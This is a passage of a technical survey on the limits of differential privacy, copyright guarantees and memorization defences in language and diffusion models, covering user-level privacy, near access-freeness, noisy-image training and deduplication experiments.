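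Both methods make the model worse. Chua and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. With at most ten emails per sender, perplexity was 19.5 without noise, 28.5 at ε = 8 and 35.2 at ε = 1. It rose much less on a set of book summaries with the book as the privacy unit, from 25.6 to 27.3 at ε = 1. The cap also makes the model worse because it discards text. Lowering it from ten emails to two raised perplexity from 19.5 to 23.0 even without noise.

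### Secrets that several people share

User-level DP, which makes the person the unit of protection, works if each person's secrets appear only in that person's text. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, argue that this is rarely true of language. In their example, Alice texts Bob about her divorce. Bob replies with a question about custody of the children, and later tells Charlie. Deleting everything Alice wrote leaves the divorce in Bob's messages. User-level DP compares a model trained on all the messages with one trained without Alice's. Both could have learned of the divorce from Bob's messages, so the guarantee does not stop either from revealing it. Brown, Lee and colleagues also found an email in the Enron data in which an employee sent his wife's social security number to a colleague. She did not work at Enron, so the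 data may contain no text of hers to remove.

A group guarantee could cover everyone who knows a secret, but Brown and colleagues point out that there is no natural limit on how many people that is. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore shell companies, for over a year before publishing anything. At ε = 2 per person, the guarantee for a group of 300 is ε = 600. Deduplication would not solve this either, because emails about the same secret need not resemble each other. Ideally, the guarantee would apply to each secret, but then somebody would have to decide which passages reveal it, including indirect ones such as Bob's question about custody. DP became attractive partly because it avoids such decisions. Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models only on text that its writers meant for the public.

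They do not dispute the theorem, and they accept that a user is better off if a given model is trained with DP than without it. They object to presenting the result as a promise that people's secrets are safe. This objection is convincing for conversations but much less so for data such as a search history, which only one person writes. *How to DP-fy Your Data* likewise recommends user-level units where secrets are strongly tied to a single user.

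Developers can narrow the gap by assigning each record to several people. Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025), in *It's My Data Too*, assign each email to its sender and all its recipients. Two datasets are then neighbours if they differ in the text of any or all of the emails that one person sent or received. Alice's guarantee therefore covers Bob's question about custody, because she received it.

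The developer must again discard data, because the training set may include only a limited number of emails per person. Ganesh and colleagues give an example of five emails among four people, with Bob on four of the emails. If the limit is two emails per person, the developer can keep only two of Bob's four, plus the one he is not on. Finding the largest permissible selection from a large dataset is computationally intractable in general, so they use an approximate method, which tends to favour emails with few recipients.

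Bob's message to Charlie about Alice is not protected on her behalf, because she neither sent nor received it. The definition would allow a developer to assign the message to her as well, since it is about her. But software would have to recognise her in a sentence like "she's getting a divorce". Brown and colleagues started from this difficulty.

### What a model may learn about groups

Differential privacy also allows a model to learn facts about a population, which anyone can then apply to a person who was never in the data.

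| | Lung disease | No lung disease |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 3,000 | 17,000 |
| Non-smokers | 4,000 | 76,000 |

Adding or removing one patient changes one of the four counts by 1. The hospital can therefore publish all four with ε = 0.1, a very strong guarantee, by adding random noise with a standard deviation of about 14 to each. The true rate of disease among smokers is 15%, and the rate calculated from the published counts will usually be within 0.1 percentage points of that.

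Noel Adler has never been to this hospital. An insurer who knows nothing about Adler would estimate the risk of lung disease at 7%, the average for all patients. If the insurer sees Adler smoking, the published counts raise the estimate to 15%, and Adler may have to pay more. Adler could not have prevented this by withholding a record, because the data included none. Adding one would have changed the rate by less than 0.005 percentage points.

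The same applies to a language model that learns the association from medical notes. Chua and colleagues note that DP training can still learn the distributional properties of a dataset. Brown and colleagues note that DP protects people only as far as withholding their own data would. This limit is hard to call a defect, since a definition that ruled out the inference about Adler would also rule out medical research. Preventing the insurer from using the inference is a matter for insurance law.

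DP protects small groups better than large ones. With the same noise, the counts reveal almost nothing about a pattern that holds only in one family of five. But DP cannot distinguish a medical pattern in 3,000 records from a secret that 300 journalists discuss, because both are regularities across many records. Lowering ε to 0.01 would give the journalists a modest group guarantee of ε = 3, but it would equally limit what the model can learn from any other 300 records.

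### Data outside the private computation

Many developers apply DP only when fine-tuning a model already trained on public text or images, because training with DP from scratch lowers quality so much. On ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs, the best result that *Position* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022) cites for DP training without other data is 39.4% accuracy at ε = 8. DP fine-tuning of a model pretrained on four billion web images reached 86.8% at ε = 1. For language, *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Yu, Naik and colleagues, 2021) reports 87.8% at ε = 6.7 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, against 90.2% without DP.

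Differentially private fine-tuning does not protect the pretraining data. Tramèr and colleagues imagine a company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on its users' chats with ε = 0.1 and advertises the model as privacy-preserving. A user called Peter W. types "The phone number of Peter W. is:" and the model completes it correctly. The company can truthfully reply that the number came from the web and not from the chats. Peter W. is a real person, and GPT-2 had memorized his number from a document he had posted for another purpose.

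The case for treating web text as public is that anyone could already read it. On this view, the privacy loss happened when someone published the number, and the company's claim is true as long as people understand which data it covers. The benefit is also large, as the ImageNet figures show, and some sources, such as Wikipedia, carry little risk.

Tramèr and colleagues answer that people post things for a particular audience, and sometimes do not know that their words are online. GPT-2's training data included the transcript of a private group chat about politics. The coding assistant Copilot reportedly reproduced a cryptocurrency wallet key that its owner had uploaded by accident. A model can spread such details much further than an obscure web page would. Tramèr and colleagues compare this to doxing, which harms a person by gathering their scattered details in one place, even if each was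 already public. They also doubt that better public education would help, since people already find DP hard to understand without having to keep track of two classes of data.

Both sides agree on what the theorem covers. A more exact label, such as "fine-tuned with DP on customer chats", would resolve the complaint about misleading advertising, but the model would still output Peter W.'s number. That harm depends on what is in the pretraining data, and the argument that the text was already public is much weaker for a leaked key than for an encyclopedia article.

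Tramèr and colleagues also question how much public pretraining helps with truly sensitive data. Most tests use "private" images of everyday objects that resemble the public images, but medical scans may not resemble them. Later work they cite got good results on chest X-rays after public pretraining, but did not compare them with private training from scratch.

Alternatively, developers can also apply DP to pretraining, as Google did with VaultGemma, whose guarantee covers individual sequences of web text. Ted recommends training a smaller model entirely on data the developer understands.

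The guarantee also does not cover documents that a system looks up while answering. Suppose a company's chatbot searches the staff's mailboxes and adds the most relevant emails to the prompt. It can then quote Adler's code even if the email containing it was never in the training data. The post-processing property does not apply, because the chatbot reads private data when it answers.

DP training also does not hide users' prompts from the company that runs the model. Tramèr and colleagues describe a trade-off between protecting training data and protecting prompts. A small model can run on the user's own device, but may need fine-tuning without DP to be accurate enough. A large model can reach the same accuracy with DP, but users have to send their prompts to a server.

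Protecting prompts takes a separate mechanism. *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) uses local DP, which randomizes each person's data before anyone else receives it. The usual bound must then hold between any two possible inputs, which also limits how much of the user's question reaches the provider. If the software randomizes characters one by one, the ε's add up, so a 20-character account number has 20 times the ε of a single character. If the provider later uses the prompts for training, the choice of unit matters again. For example, the DP method in *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) uses a single prompt as its unit of protection, not a person.

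### Copyright and copies of a work

DP limits a record's influence, whatever the record contains, while copyright protects only how a work expresses something. Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2023) therefore argue in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* that DP is both too strict and too lenient as a test for infringement. It is too strict because the law lets authors draw heavily on other people's ideas and facts, and sometimes on their expression. For instance, the US Supreme Court sided with the rap group 2 Live Crew, who had copied parts of "Oh, Pretty Woman" for a parody.

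Differential privacy is too lenient as a safeguard for copyright because protected expression can reach a model through other works. The photographer Lynn Goldsmith allowed Andy Warhol to base one illustration on her portrait of the singer Prince, and he made 16 works from the portrait. A model trained on Warhol's series could reproduce what was original in Goldsmith's photograph without being trained on the photograph itself. If the privacy unit is one image, the guarantee compares training on all 16 works with training on 15, and both sets contain her expression.

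Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that DP does limit copying when the data contain no such overlap. The condition is that at most one training item derives from any copyrighted work. Let β be the highest probability that a user would produce something too similar to a work if the model had been trained without it, and let N be the number of copyrighted works behind the training data. The probability that the user copies any protected work is then at most

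(e^ε · N + 1) · β + N · δ.

With 10,000 works, ε = 2, a negligible δ and a β of one in a million, the limit is about 7.4%. Cohen considers such a dataset feasible but expensive for tens of thousands of items, and hopeless for pretraining a large model. Nobody, including the user, can check a user's β.

DP is also stronger than copyright requires. Revealing a diagnosis can take a single bit and still be a serious breach of privacy, whereas a few bits are too little to infringe copyright. This difference is one motivation for near access-freeness, a guarantee that Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, aimed specifically at copying. For each copyrighted work C, it requires a "safe" model that had no access to C. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every such work, every prompt x and every output y,

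p(y | x) ≤ 2^k · safe_C(y | x).

A model trained without a long poem has almost no chance of producing it by accident, so a protected model with a small k is also very unlikely to produce it.

To build such a model, Vyas and colleagues split the data in two, with each copyrighted work in only one half, and train a model on each half. For every possible output, they take the lower of the two models' probabilities, and they rescale the results to sum to 1. Suppose that, for some prompt, one model gives a memorized poem a probability of 0.4 and the other gives it 10⁻²⁰. If the lower values for all outputs sum to 0.5, rescaling doubles the poem's 10⁻²⁰ to 2 × 10⁻²⁰, and k for this prompt is 1 bit. Unlike DP-SGD, the method adds no noise.

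Cohen's main objection is that a model can satisfy the definition and still enable verbatim copying. In one example, Cohen constructs a training method whose models look up works by a description of their ideas. Given a description of the poem, the model that has seen it assigns it a probability of 1 and everything else 0. The lower of the two models' probabilities is then zero for every output except the poem, and rescaling lifts the poem from 10⁻²⁰ to 1. The user gets an exact copy without typing any of the poem's text. Vyas and colleagues' theorem still holds, but k for this prompt is about 66 bits, so the bound no longer limits anything.

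Requiring a small k for every prompt does not solve the problem, because near access-freeness applies to one prompt at a time. Each reply may leak up to k bits, and Cohen proves that for any k above zero there are models from which a user with enough prompts can reconstruct the whole training set. A DP guarantee does not weaken as the user sends more prompts. However, Cohen designed these models to fail and grants that near access-freeness may be useful in many natural settings.

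*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) pairs a capable model that may have memorized copyrighted books with a small one trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At each token, the method blends the two models' probabilities, staying as close to the capable model as it can within a budget for divergence from the small one. Any budget left unused on easy tokens carries over to later ones. In tests with passages from 16 copyrighted novels, the method removed up to 75% of the difference in measured copying between the two models, while the text stayed nearly as fluent and accurate as the capable model's.

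Their main guarantee is weaker than the inequality above because it limits the average of log₂(p/safe) over possible replies, not its maximum. An average of 10 bits still permits a 1% chance of reproducing a passage that has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ under the safe model. A maximum of 10 bits would limit that chance to 2⁻⁹⁹⁰. He and colleagues also prove a version for the maximum, but both versions cover only one prompt at a time. Openly licensed training text is not a complete safeguard either. Cohen warns that even a licensed adaptation can lead a model to copy the original without permission.

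Near access-freeness also restricts only what a model outputs. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that a model could satisfy it with the entire training set encoded in its weights, which DP would rule out. Courts disagree about whether such encoding matters. *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) reports that a Munich court found in November 2025 that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of song lyrics, while an English court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy. Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to treat a model as containing a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. Under the Munich court's approach, a developer could satisfy near access-freeness and still be liable for what the weights contain.

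## A diffusion training method that reduces copying without a guarantee

In *Does Generation Require Memorization?*, Shah, Kalavasis and colleagues (2026) present an empirical defence for image generators. They train a diffusion model partly on noisy images, so that it copies fewer training images at the same image quality. Their theory is enough to show which parts of a proof are missing. They state that the method has no privacy guarantees or optimality properties and still lacks an end-to-end analysis.

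### The perfect solution replays the training set

A diffusion model that minimized its training loss perfectly would estimate the clean image behind a noisy one as a weighted average of the training images. The noise level, σ, is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel, and pixel values run from −1 to 1. For a noisy image x, this perfect solution is

Σ wᵢxᵢ, where wᵢ is proportional to exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²).

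Suppose the only two training images, A and B, are at squared distances of 100 and 132 from x. At σ = 4, A gets 73% of the weight and B gets 27%, so the estimate is a blend. At σ = 1, A gets about nine million times as much weight as B, and the estimate is simply A. This is why generation with the perfect solution ends on a training image.

Early stopping, which Bonnaire and colleagues studied, stops training before the network reaches this solution. Shah and colleagues instead change the training objective, but only at high noise levels. They base this distinction between noise levels on a theorem about classification.

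### Feldman's argument for memorizing rare examples

In classification, a model assigns a label to each input. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proved that for some kinds of data the most accurate classifiers have to memorize labels, including labels that turn out to be useless. The proof treats the data as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as animal species, most of which are rare.

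Suppose half of all animals belong to 500 common species that each make up 0.1% of the total, and the other half to 50,000 rare species that each make up 0.001%. In a training set of 1,000 photographs, about 184 of the common species and 495 of the rare ones will appear exactly once. If the other photographs give no clue to these labels, a model can get them right only by memorizing them. A label from a common species is worth memorizing because it helps with 0.1% of all future animals, while one from a rare species helps with only 0.001%.

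However, a single photograph doesn't show how common its species is. A model that gets all 679 labels wrong has an error rate about 19 percentage points higher than one that memorizes them. Getting only the 495 rarer species wrong would add 0.5 points, but the model can't identify them.

Feldman's general result is

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ · (expected number of singletons the model gets wrong),

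where a singleton is a training example that is alone in its subpopulation. The coefficient is

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹],

where α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. In words, τ₁ is the average frequency of the subpopulations that appear exactly once among n examples. For the animals it is 0.00028, or 0.28/n.

Feldman also calculates τ₁ for the Zipf distribution, a standard model of long-tailed data in which the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, τ₁ is at least about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are singletons. The optimal error is about 15% with ten classes, and a model that does not fit the singletons has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

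This implies that DP lowers accuracy, because a small ε rules out memorizing individual labels. Feldman cites a house-number classifier that reached 82.7% accuracy with DP and 92.8% without it. The gap fits the theory, although the noise in DP training may lower accuracy for other reasons too. The theory also depends on how the data are distributed. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes a later information-theoretic proof that accurate learners must memorize singletons, but says it is unclear how well such settings match typical datasets.

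### What noise does to rare examples

Shah and colleagues replace the wrong labels in Feldman's argument with denoising error at one fixed noise level. Their version is

total error ≥ error on images outside the training set + τ₁ · (error on singletons).

At low noise, rare subpopulations stay distinct, and a model may have to fit singletons to do well. High noise makes the subpopulations merge. For example, if two clusters of images have a spread of 1 and centres 6 apart, the best guess at which cluster a clean image came from is right 99.9% of the time. This falls to 99.6% with noise of σ = 0.5 and to 66% with σ = 7.

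When subpopulations merge, their frequencies add up. If noise merged all the animal species into ten equally common groups, a training set of 1,000 photographs would practically never contain a group with only one member, so a model would gain nothing by memorizing isolated photographs. The penalty for not memorizing disappears because there are no singletons left for τ₁ to multiply. Shah and colleagues describe this as a fall in τ₁, but τ₁ is an average frequency and can rise when groups merge.

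The theory makes the idea plausible, but it has gaps. The formal proof of merging covers only pairs of Gaussian clusters that overlap almost completely from the start, so a guess at which cluster a point came from would be right at most 50.1% of the time even with clean data. A direct calculation like the one above shows the same trend for well-separated Gaussian clusters, but photographs do not form Gaussian clusters. For data such as photographs, Feldman also has to assume that a model's prediction on one example is correlated with its predictions on the rest of the subpopulation. The theorem of Shah and colleagues does not include this assumption, so it does not establish that fitting one training photograph improves the estimates for similar ones.

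### The algorithm

The developer first chooses a noise level at which to split training, called σₙ here. The algorithm then works as follows.

1. Before training, add noise of level σₙ to every training image once, and store the noisy copies.
2. At each training step, draw a random batch from the clean images and the noisy copies together.
3. For each clean image in the batch, choose a noise level below σₙ, add that much noise, and train the network to recover the clean image.
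4. For each noisy copy, choose a noise level σ above σₙ, add enough noise to reach it, and train the network to recover the noisy copy.

Generation then runs as usual, from high noise to low.

The network always outputs an estimate of the clean image, so the fourth step needs a way to compare that estimate with a noisy copy. The copy lies between the clean image and the noisier input x, and its expected value is

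(1 − σₙ²/σ²) · clean estimate + (σₙ²/σ²) · x.

With σₙ = 4 and σ = 5, the weights are 0.36 for the network's clean estimate and 0.64 for x. If a pixel of x has the value 3 and the clean estimate is 0.5, the predicted value in the noisy copy is 0.18 + 1.92 = 2.10. If the stored value is 2.3, the error is 0.2, and training adjusts the network to reduce it. With enough data, this objective leads to the same clean estimates as the usual one, although this part of training never uses a clean image.

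The algorithm adds noise to each image only once because averaging many copies with different noise would recover the image. In the experiments with 300 images, training ran for 30,000 steps with 256 examples each, so it used each noisy copy about 12,800 times. If the noise had been fresh each time, at level 4, averaging the copies would have left noise of only 0.035, and the image would have been almost clear.

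Shah and colleagues prove that a perfect solution to the high-noise objective still memorizes, but at level σₙ it reproduces the noisy copies. They expect these to be harder for a real network to memorize than clean images, because random noise has no pattern that would let the network store it compactly. They also argue that even perfectly memorized noisy copies do not contain enough information to recover the training images exactly.

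### Results with 300 to 3,000 images

The main experiments used FFHQ, a collection of face photographs. Shah and colleagues measured quality by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images, where lower is better. To measure copying, they used DINOv2 to compare each generated image with its nearest training image. DINOv2 is a network that turns images into lists of numbers, with similar images getting similar lists. In the table, a close match is a similarity above 0.9, their threshold for an exact copy on this dataset.

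| Training images | FID, standard | FID, new method | Close matches, standard | Close matches, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 16.2 | 15.1 | 47.9% | 29.9% |
| 1,000 | 12.3 | 11.3 | 33.9% | 7.5% |
| 3,000 | 6.42 | 6.46 | 0.46% | 0.42% |

The method works best here with 1,000 training images. With 300, three in ten generated faces still closely match a training image. With 3,000, standard training already copies so little that the method can barely reduce it further.

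Results were similar on two other datasets. With 300 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the rate of exact copies fell from 56.6% to 9.6%. With 3,000 images, the rate was below 0.1% under either method. On a reduced version of ImageNet with 1,000 images, the rate fell from 25.9% to 5.5%. FID improved slightly in all cases.

The size of the benefit depends on the similarity threshold. For 1,000 faces, the rate of similarity above 0.85, which Shah and colleagues interpret as potential memorization, fell from 55.4% to 32.1%. They measured copying only in generated images, so a low rate is not evidence that a membership attack on the weights would fail.

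The method has little effect on its own when a model generates images from text prompts. Shah and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2, a text-to-image model, on 10,000 captioned images. The average similarity between a generated image and its nearest training image barely changed, from 0.378 to 0.373, and FID rose from 18.2 to 18.3. Some prompts lead such a model to the same training image whatever noise it starts from, and adding noise to the training images does not break that link. The method helped somewhat when combined with a defence aimed at the prompt. Similarity fell from 0.208 with that defence alone to 0.192 with both, and FID fell from 21.4 to 20.7.

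### Copying arises at medium noise levels

Shah and colleagues attribute their results to the high-noise part of generation, which determines an image's overall structure. Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, located the copying more precisely by switching between two models during generation. One was trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and copied in 92.2% of its samples, and the other was trained on 50,000 images and never copied.

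Using the large-data model in place of the small-data model only at noise levels from 0.14 to 8.4 reduced copying from 92.2% to zero. The reverse swap raised it from zero to 92.2%. Swapping the models above 8.4 or below 0.14 made almost no difference.

Dodson and colleagues offer an explanation for both ends of the noise range. At very high noise, even the perfect solution is a blurry average that doesn't single out any training image. At very low noise, the perfect solution copies training images, but real networks do not learn it fully because the training inputs cover only small regions around those images. At noise levels in between, the perfect solution also copies, and the training inputs cover a large enough region for a network to learn it.

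In a test with 300 faces, Shah and colleagues got good results with splits between 0.4 and 4, all within this middle range. With a much lower or higher split, the results returned to those of standard training. Their method therefore probably works by changing training in the upper part of the middle range, and the highest noise levels may matter little.

Membership attacks also point to the middle of the noise range. In *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow*, Rao and Moyer (2026) tested these attacks on rectified flow, a close relative of diffusion models that moves from noise to image along straight lines. The attacks worked best at the midpoint, where image and noise have equal weight, which corresponds to σ = 1.

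### Noisy training images are not differential privacy

Unlike DP-SGD, Shah and colleagues' method does not limit how much any one example can contribute. Below σₙ, it trains the network on clean images without clipping their gradients or adding noise to the gradient sum. One unusual image could therefore change the weights by an amount with no known bound. The network uses the same weights at all noise levels, so what it learns from clean images can also affect its estimates at high noise.

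A network trained only on the noisy copies would have a DP guarantee, because everything done after adding the noise is post-processing. But the guarantee would be almost worthless. Its strength depends on μ, the sensitivity divided by the standard deviation of the noise. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) and *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (2026) both note that this measure is exact for Gaussian noise, so a better analysis could not improve the guarantee.

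A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers between −1 and 1. Under the replace-one rule, the worst case is a completely black image in place of a completely white one. Every number then changes by 2, and the distance between the images is 2 · √3072, or about 111. With noise of level 4, the top of the range that worked well on faces,

μ = 111 / 4 ≈ 28.

*Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) gives the exact formula for converting μ to ε and δ, which yields an ε of about 515 at δ = 10⁻⁶. *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Kulynych and Honkela, 2026) recommends a simpler conversion based on the success of membership attacks, in which μ is about one fifth of ε. Extended to a μ this large, it gives an ε of about 140. By either measure there is practically no protection. In the worst case,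 an attacker who mistook only one non-member in 10¹⁰⁰ for a member could still identify nearly every member.

Most pairs of photographs are much closer together than a black image and a white one, but the noise does not hide the differences between them well either. Dodson and colleagues found that, for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at a noise level of 2.25, a single training image still gets about 95% of the weight in the perfect solution on average. Someone who had the candidate images could usually tell which one a noisy copy came from.

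Adding more noise would not make the approach work. An ε of 2 at δ = 10⁻⁶ requires a μ of about 0.45, which means a noise level of 246. Dodson and colleagues' models start generation at level 80, where almost nothing of an image is visible already.

Noise in diffusion training can easily be mistaken for privacy noise. According to *How to DP-fy Your Data*, a method called dp-promise relies on the diffusion noise for privacy at high noise levels and uses DP-SGD only at low ones. *DPImageBench* (2025), a comparison of DP image generators, argues that this does not satisfy DP, because training also uses the exact noise that was added. If a pixel has the value 0.5 and the noise is 2.4, the noisy value is 2.9, and anyone who knows the noise can subtract it to recover the original. Shah and colleagues avoid this error, since their high-noise objective never uses the noise that produced the stored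 copies. But at low noise levels their method trains on clean images without protection, whereas dp-promise applies DP-SGD.

### Better than the alternatives tried, but not proved optimal

A training method is optimal if no other method could memorize less at the same output quality. Shah and colleagues show that standard training is not optimal for small datasets by presenting a better method. To show that their own method is optimal, they would need a lower bound on memorization that holds for all possible methods, and no such bound exists. Such a bound might state, for example, that any method with an FID of 11.3 after training on 1,000 faces must produce at least 7.5% close matches.

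The paper compares the new method with two other defences, one that hides random parts of the training images and one that trains only on noisy images. With 1,000 faces, hiding parts of the images gave 10.1% close matches and an FID of 15.7, both worse than the new method's results. Training only on noisy images gave 6.5% close matches, slightly fewer than the new method's 7.5%, but a much worse FID of 25.6.

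Other methods may do better than Shah and colleagues'. Dodson and colleagues trained a model on 2,000 pictures of cars, skipping noise levels from 1 to 5. Copying fell from 78.8% to 0.7% and FID improved from 3.72 to 2.35, again without a guarantee. The two studies used different data and measures of copying, so their figures cannot be used to tell which method is better.

Feldman's theorem is the right kind of lower bound because it compares every classifier with the best achievable one. The version for diffusion models is weaker because its right-hand side includes the method's own error on images outside the training set, which can vary between methods. The inequality therefore allows a method to fit singletons poorly and make up for it with better estimates on new images. It also applies only to denoising error at one noise level, whereas FID and close matches are measured on finished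 images.

*Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) proves a different lower bound, on the gap between the perfect solution for a training set and the correct solution for the distribution the set was drawn from, when that distribution is a mixture. A model that matches its training set perfectly is therefore wrong for new images. This is encouraging because it means that copying and good generation are different targets, but it does not establish how much copying a good model can avoid when it has only 1,000 images to learn from.

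### What a proof for the whole algorithm would need

An end-to-end analysis would have to follow the algorithm from the training images to the generated images, starting with how well the network learns at noise levels above the split and, separately, below it. *Improved Sample Complexity For Diffusion Model Training Without Empirical Risk Minimizer Access* (Gaur, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) divides the learning error into three parts, which come from limited data, limits on what the network can represent, and training that stops short of the minimum. In its bound for standard diffusion training, the number of examples grows with the inverse fourth power of the error, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data.

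*Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) points out that earlier theory typically assumes exact or nearly exact minimization of the training loss, which leaves out the error from incomplete training. A proof that a model does not copy cannot rely on this assumption, because a model that exactly minimizes the standard objective produces only copies of its training data.

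The analysis would also have to account for the shared network. Shah and colleagues' results describe ideal estimates at a fixed noise level, as if each level had its own network. In the actual algorithm, every training step on a clean image also changes the weights that produce the high-noise estimates. Using two separate networks would remove this difficulty, but the experiments used one.

The hardest part is probably the transition from high to low noise during generation. Shah and colleagues suggest as a possible conjecture that, under reasonable smoothness assumptions, generation will not produce memorized images if the high-noise phase has not memorized the training images, even if the later low-noise phase has. They do not prove this or specify the assumptions.

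The conjecture can hold only if the network's low-noise estimates differ enough from the perfect solution. If the low-noise phase reached that solution, it would turn practically any rough image, however original, into a training image.

The switching experiments of Dodson and colleagues provide some support for the conjecture. When the large-data model ran down to a noise level of 0.14 and the small-data model finished the image, they produced no copies. But when the small-data model handled only the levels from 8.4 down to 0.14, nearly every image was a copy. Whether the conjecture holds may therefore depend on where the split lies, and Shah and colleagues recommend splits between 0.14 and 8.4.

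Finally, a proof has to define what counts as a copy and then bound how often copies occur. *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026) has a bound of this type for diffusion models in general:

expected share of copies ≤ baseline + √(1 − e⁻ᴵ).

Here I measures how much information the model carries about its particular training set. The baseline is how often samples would count as copies by chance if they came from an average over models trained on different datasets. Copying exceeds the baseline by at most 10 percentage points if I is 0.01, and by at most 80 if I is 1. To apply the bound to Shah and colleagues' algorithm, someone would have to show that I is small.

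Even that would not amount to DP, because the bound is an average over datasets and generated images. A model could satisfy it and still copy one person's photograph far more often than anyone else's. Proving that the algorithm protects every individual would require changing the algorithm.

### A guarantee at sampling time

Cheng, Kim and Park (2026) prove a DP guarantee for generated images in *Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers* by changing how generation works. Many diffusion models add a little fresh noise at each step of generation, and they use it as privacy noise. Using it this way requires a limit on how much one training image can change each step, and nobody knows a useful limit for an ordinary network trained on private images. They considered networks whose output can change no faster than their input, but these would have needed noise as large as the whole range of possible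 images.

They therefore run the private part of generation directly from the training images, without a trained network. A weighted average of these images is the exact solution to the usual objective, and each step uses a modified version of it. They clip each image's weighted contribution to a maximum length C. They also replace the divisor that makes the weights add up to 1 with a fixed number, because the true divisor depends on private data. With n training images, adding or removing one changes the modified average by at most 2C/n. The step's noise then masks this change, as in DP-SGD.

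The total μ is the square root of the sum of the squared μ values of the individual steps. A step's μ is roughly proportional to 1/σ, where σ is the noise level, so a step at a noise level of 0.1 has about 50 times the μ of a step at level 5. When Cheng and colleagues used the full training set at every step, a single recognizable image required an ε of about 200. At an ε of about 1, the result looked like pure noise.

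Two changes made the method practical. For each generated image, it used only a small random subset of the training images, so most training images had no influence on any given output. It also stopped the private part early, added some noise back, and used a network trained on public images to finish the picture. Because the public network only post-processes the private output, it causes no further privacy loss.

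With CIFAR-10 as the private data and subsets of 50 images, the method reached an FID of 27.1 with a proven ε of at most 11.4. This bound covers all 50,000 generated images together, and each training image was used in about 50 of them. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the FID was 25.7 and ε was at most 6.8.

The guarantee could be made much stronger with little loss of quality. On CIFAR-10, ε fell to 0.3 with a shorter private part, subsets of 25 images and more public steps, while FID rose only from 27.1 to 30.4. This suggests the public network supplies much of the quality. Cheng and colleagues think smaller subsets improved FID because they weakened the private part before the public network took over.

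The method's formal guarantee comes with substantial limitations. It needs a public dataset that resembles the private one. Cheng and colleagues used ImageNet to finish CIFAR-10 images and FFHQ faces to finish CelebA faces, which are convenient matches. The developer must keep the private images available during generation and can release only the generated images, since no network is trained on the private data. The guarantee also covers a fixed number of generated images, and each additional one increases ε. A model trained with DP can generate any number of images without increasing ε, and in Cheng and colleagues' own comparison, several such models also reach a much better FID.

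The proof also doesn't extend to a normal generator whose network has learned from the private images. In the first half or so of generation, the clipped method's underlying average and a trained network point in nearly the same direction, and Cheng and colleagues use this similarity to study where leakage probably occurs. They state that it does not establish DP for the network, but their accounting suggests that the low-noise steps leak most. Shah and colleagues train on clean images at those noise levels.

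Cheng and colleagues also outline a way to train a new model with a DP guarantee. A developer could train it on their DP-generated images at high noise levels and on public images at low ones. Like the method of Shah and colleagues, this would split training by noise level, but the private images would affect the model only through a DP procedure.

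## Experiments on deduplication, output filters and other empirical defences

The most common empirical defence for language models is deduplication, which removes repeated text before training. According to *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), a small share of passages in web text recurs a great many times, including popular texts such as Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech. Models memorize these passages most readily because each repeat can further raise the probability of the same tokens during training.

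Early results for deduplication were good. *Merlin* (2026), a paper on removing repeated text from prompts, recounts two findings from 2022. Katherine Lee and colleagues cut verbatim memorization about tenfold by deleting long exact repeats from training data. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that memorization grows with the logarithm of the number of copies, so each doubling adds about the same amount. Also in 2022, Nikhil Kandpal, Eric Wallace and Colin Raffel reported that deduplication reduces privacy risks in language models. Developers now use two main methods. One deletes any run of 50 or more tokens that also occurs elsewhere in the data. The other uses MinHash to estimate how much whole documents overlap, then drops near-duplicates.

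Both methods can miss a passage that recurs with small changes in otherwise different documents. To measure how much these fuzzy duplicates matter, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, inserted a synthetic 100-token passage ten times into each of 100 public-domain books and fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the books. In some runs the ten copies were identical, and in others nine of them had some tokens replaced. They then ran a membership attack on the original passages and measured its AUC, which is the chance that the attack scores a random member above a random non-member and is 0.5 for guessing.

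| Copies in the training data | AUC |
|---|---|
| One | 0.59 |
| Ten, with 32 tokens replaced | 0.68 |
| Ten, with 4 tokens replaced | 0.87 |
| Ten identical | 0.90 |

Replacing four tokens in a passage barely reduces memorization, but it can prevent exact deduplication from detecting the copy. If one replacement falls in each quarter of the passage, the altered copy shares at most 48 tokens in a row with the original, just under the 50-token match that exact deduplication usually requires. In The Pile, a widely used training set, almost 30% of the duplicated sequences that Shilov and colleagues collected had at least one further copy with four or fewer tokens replaced.

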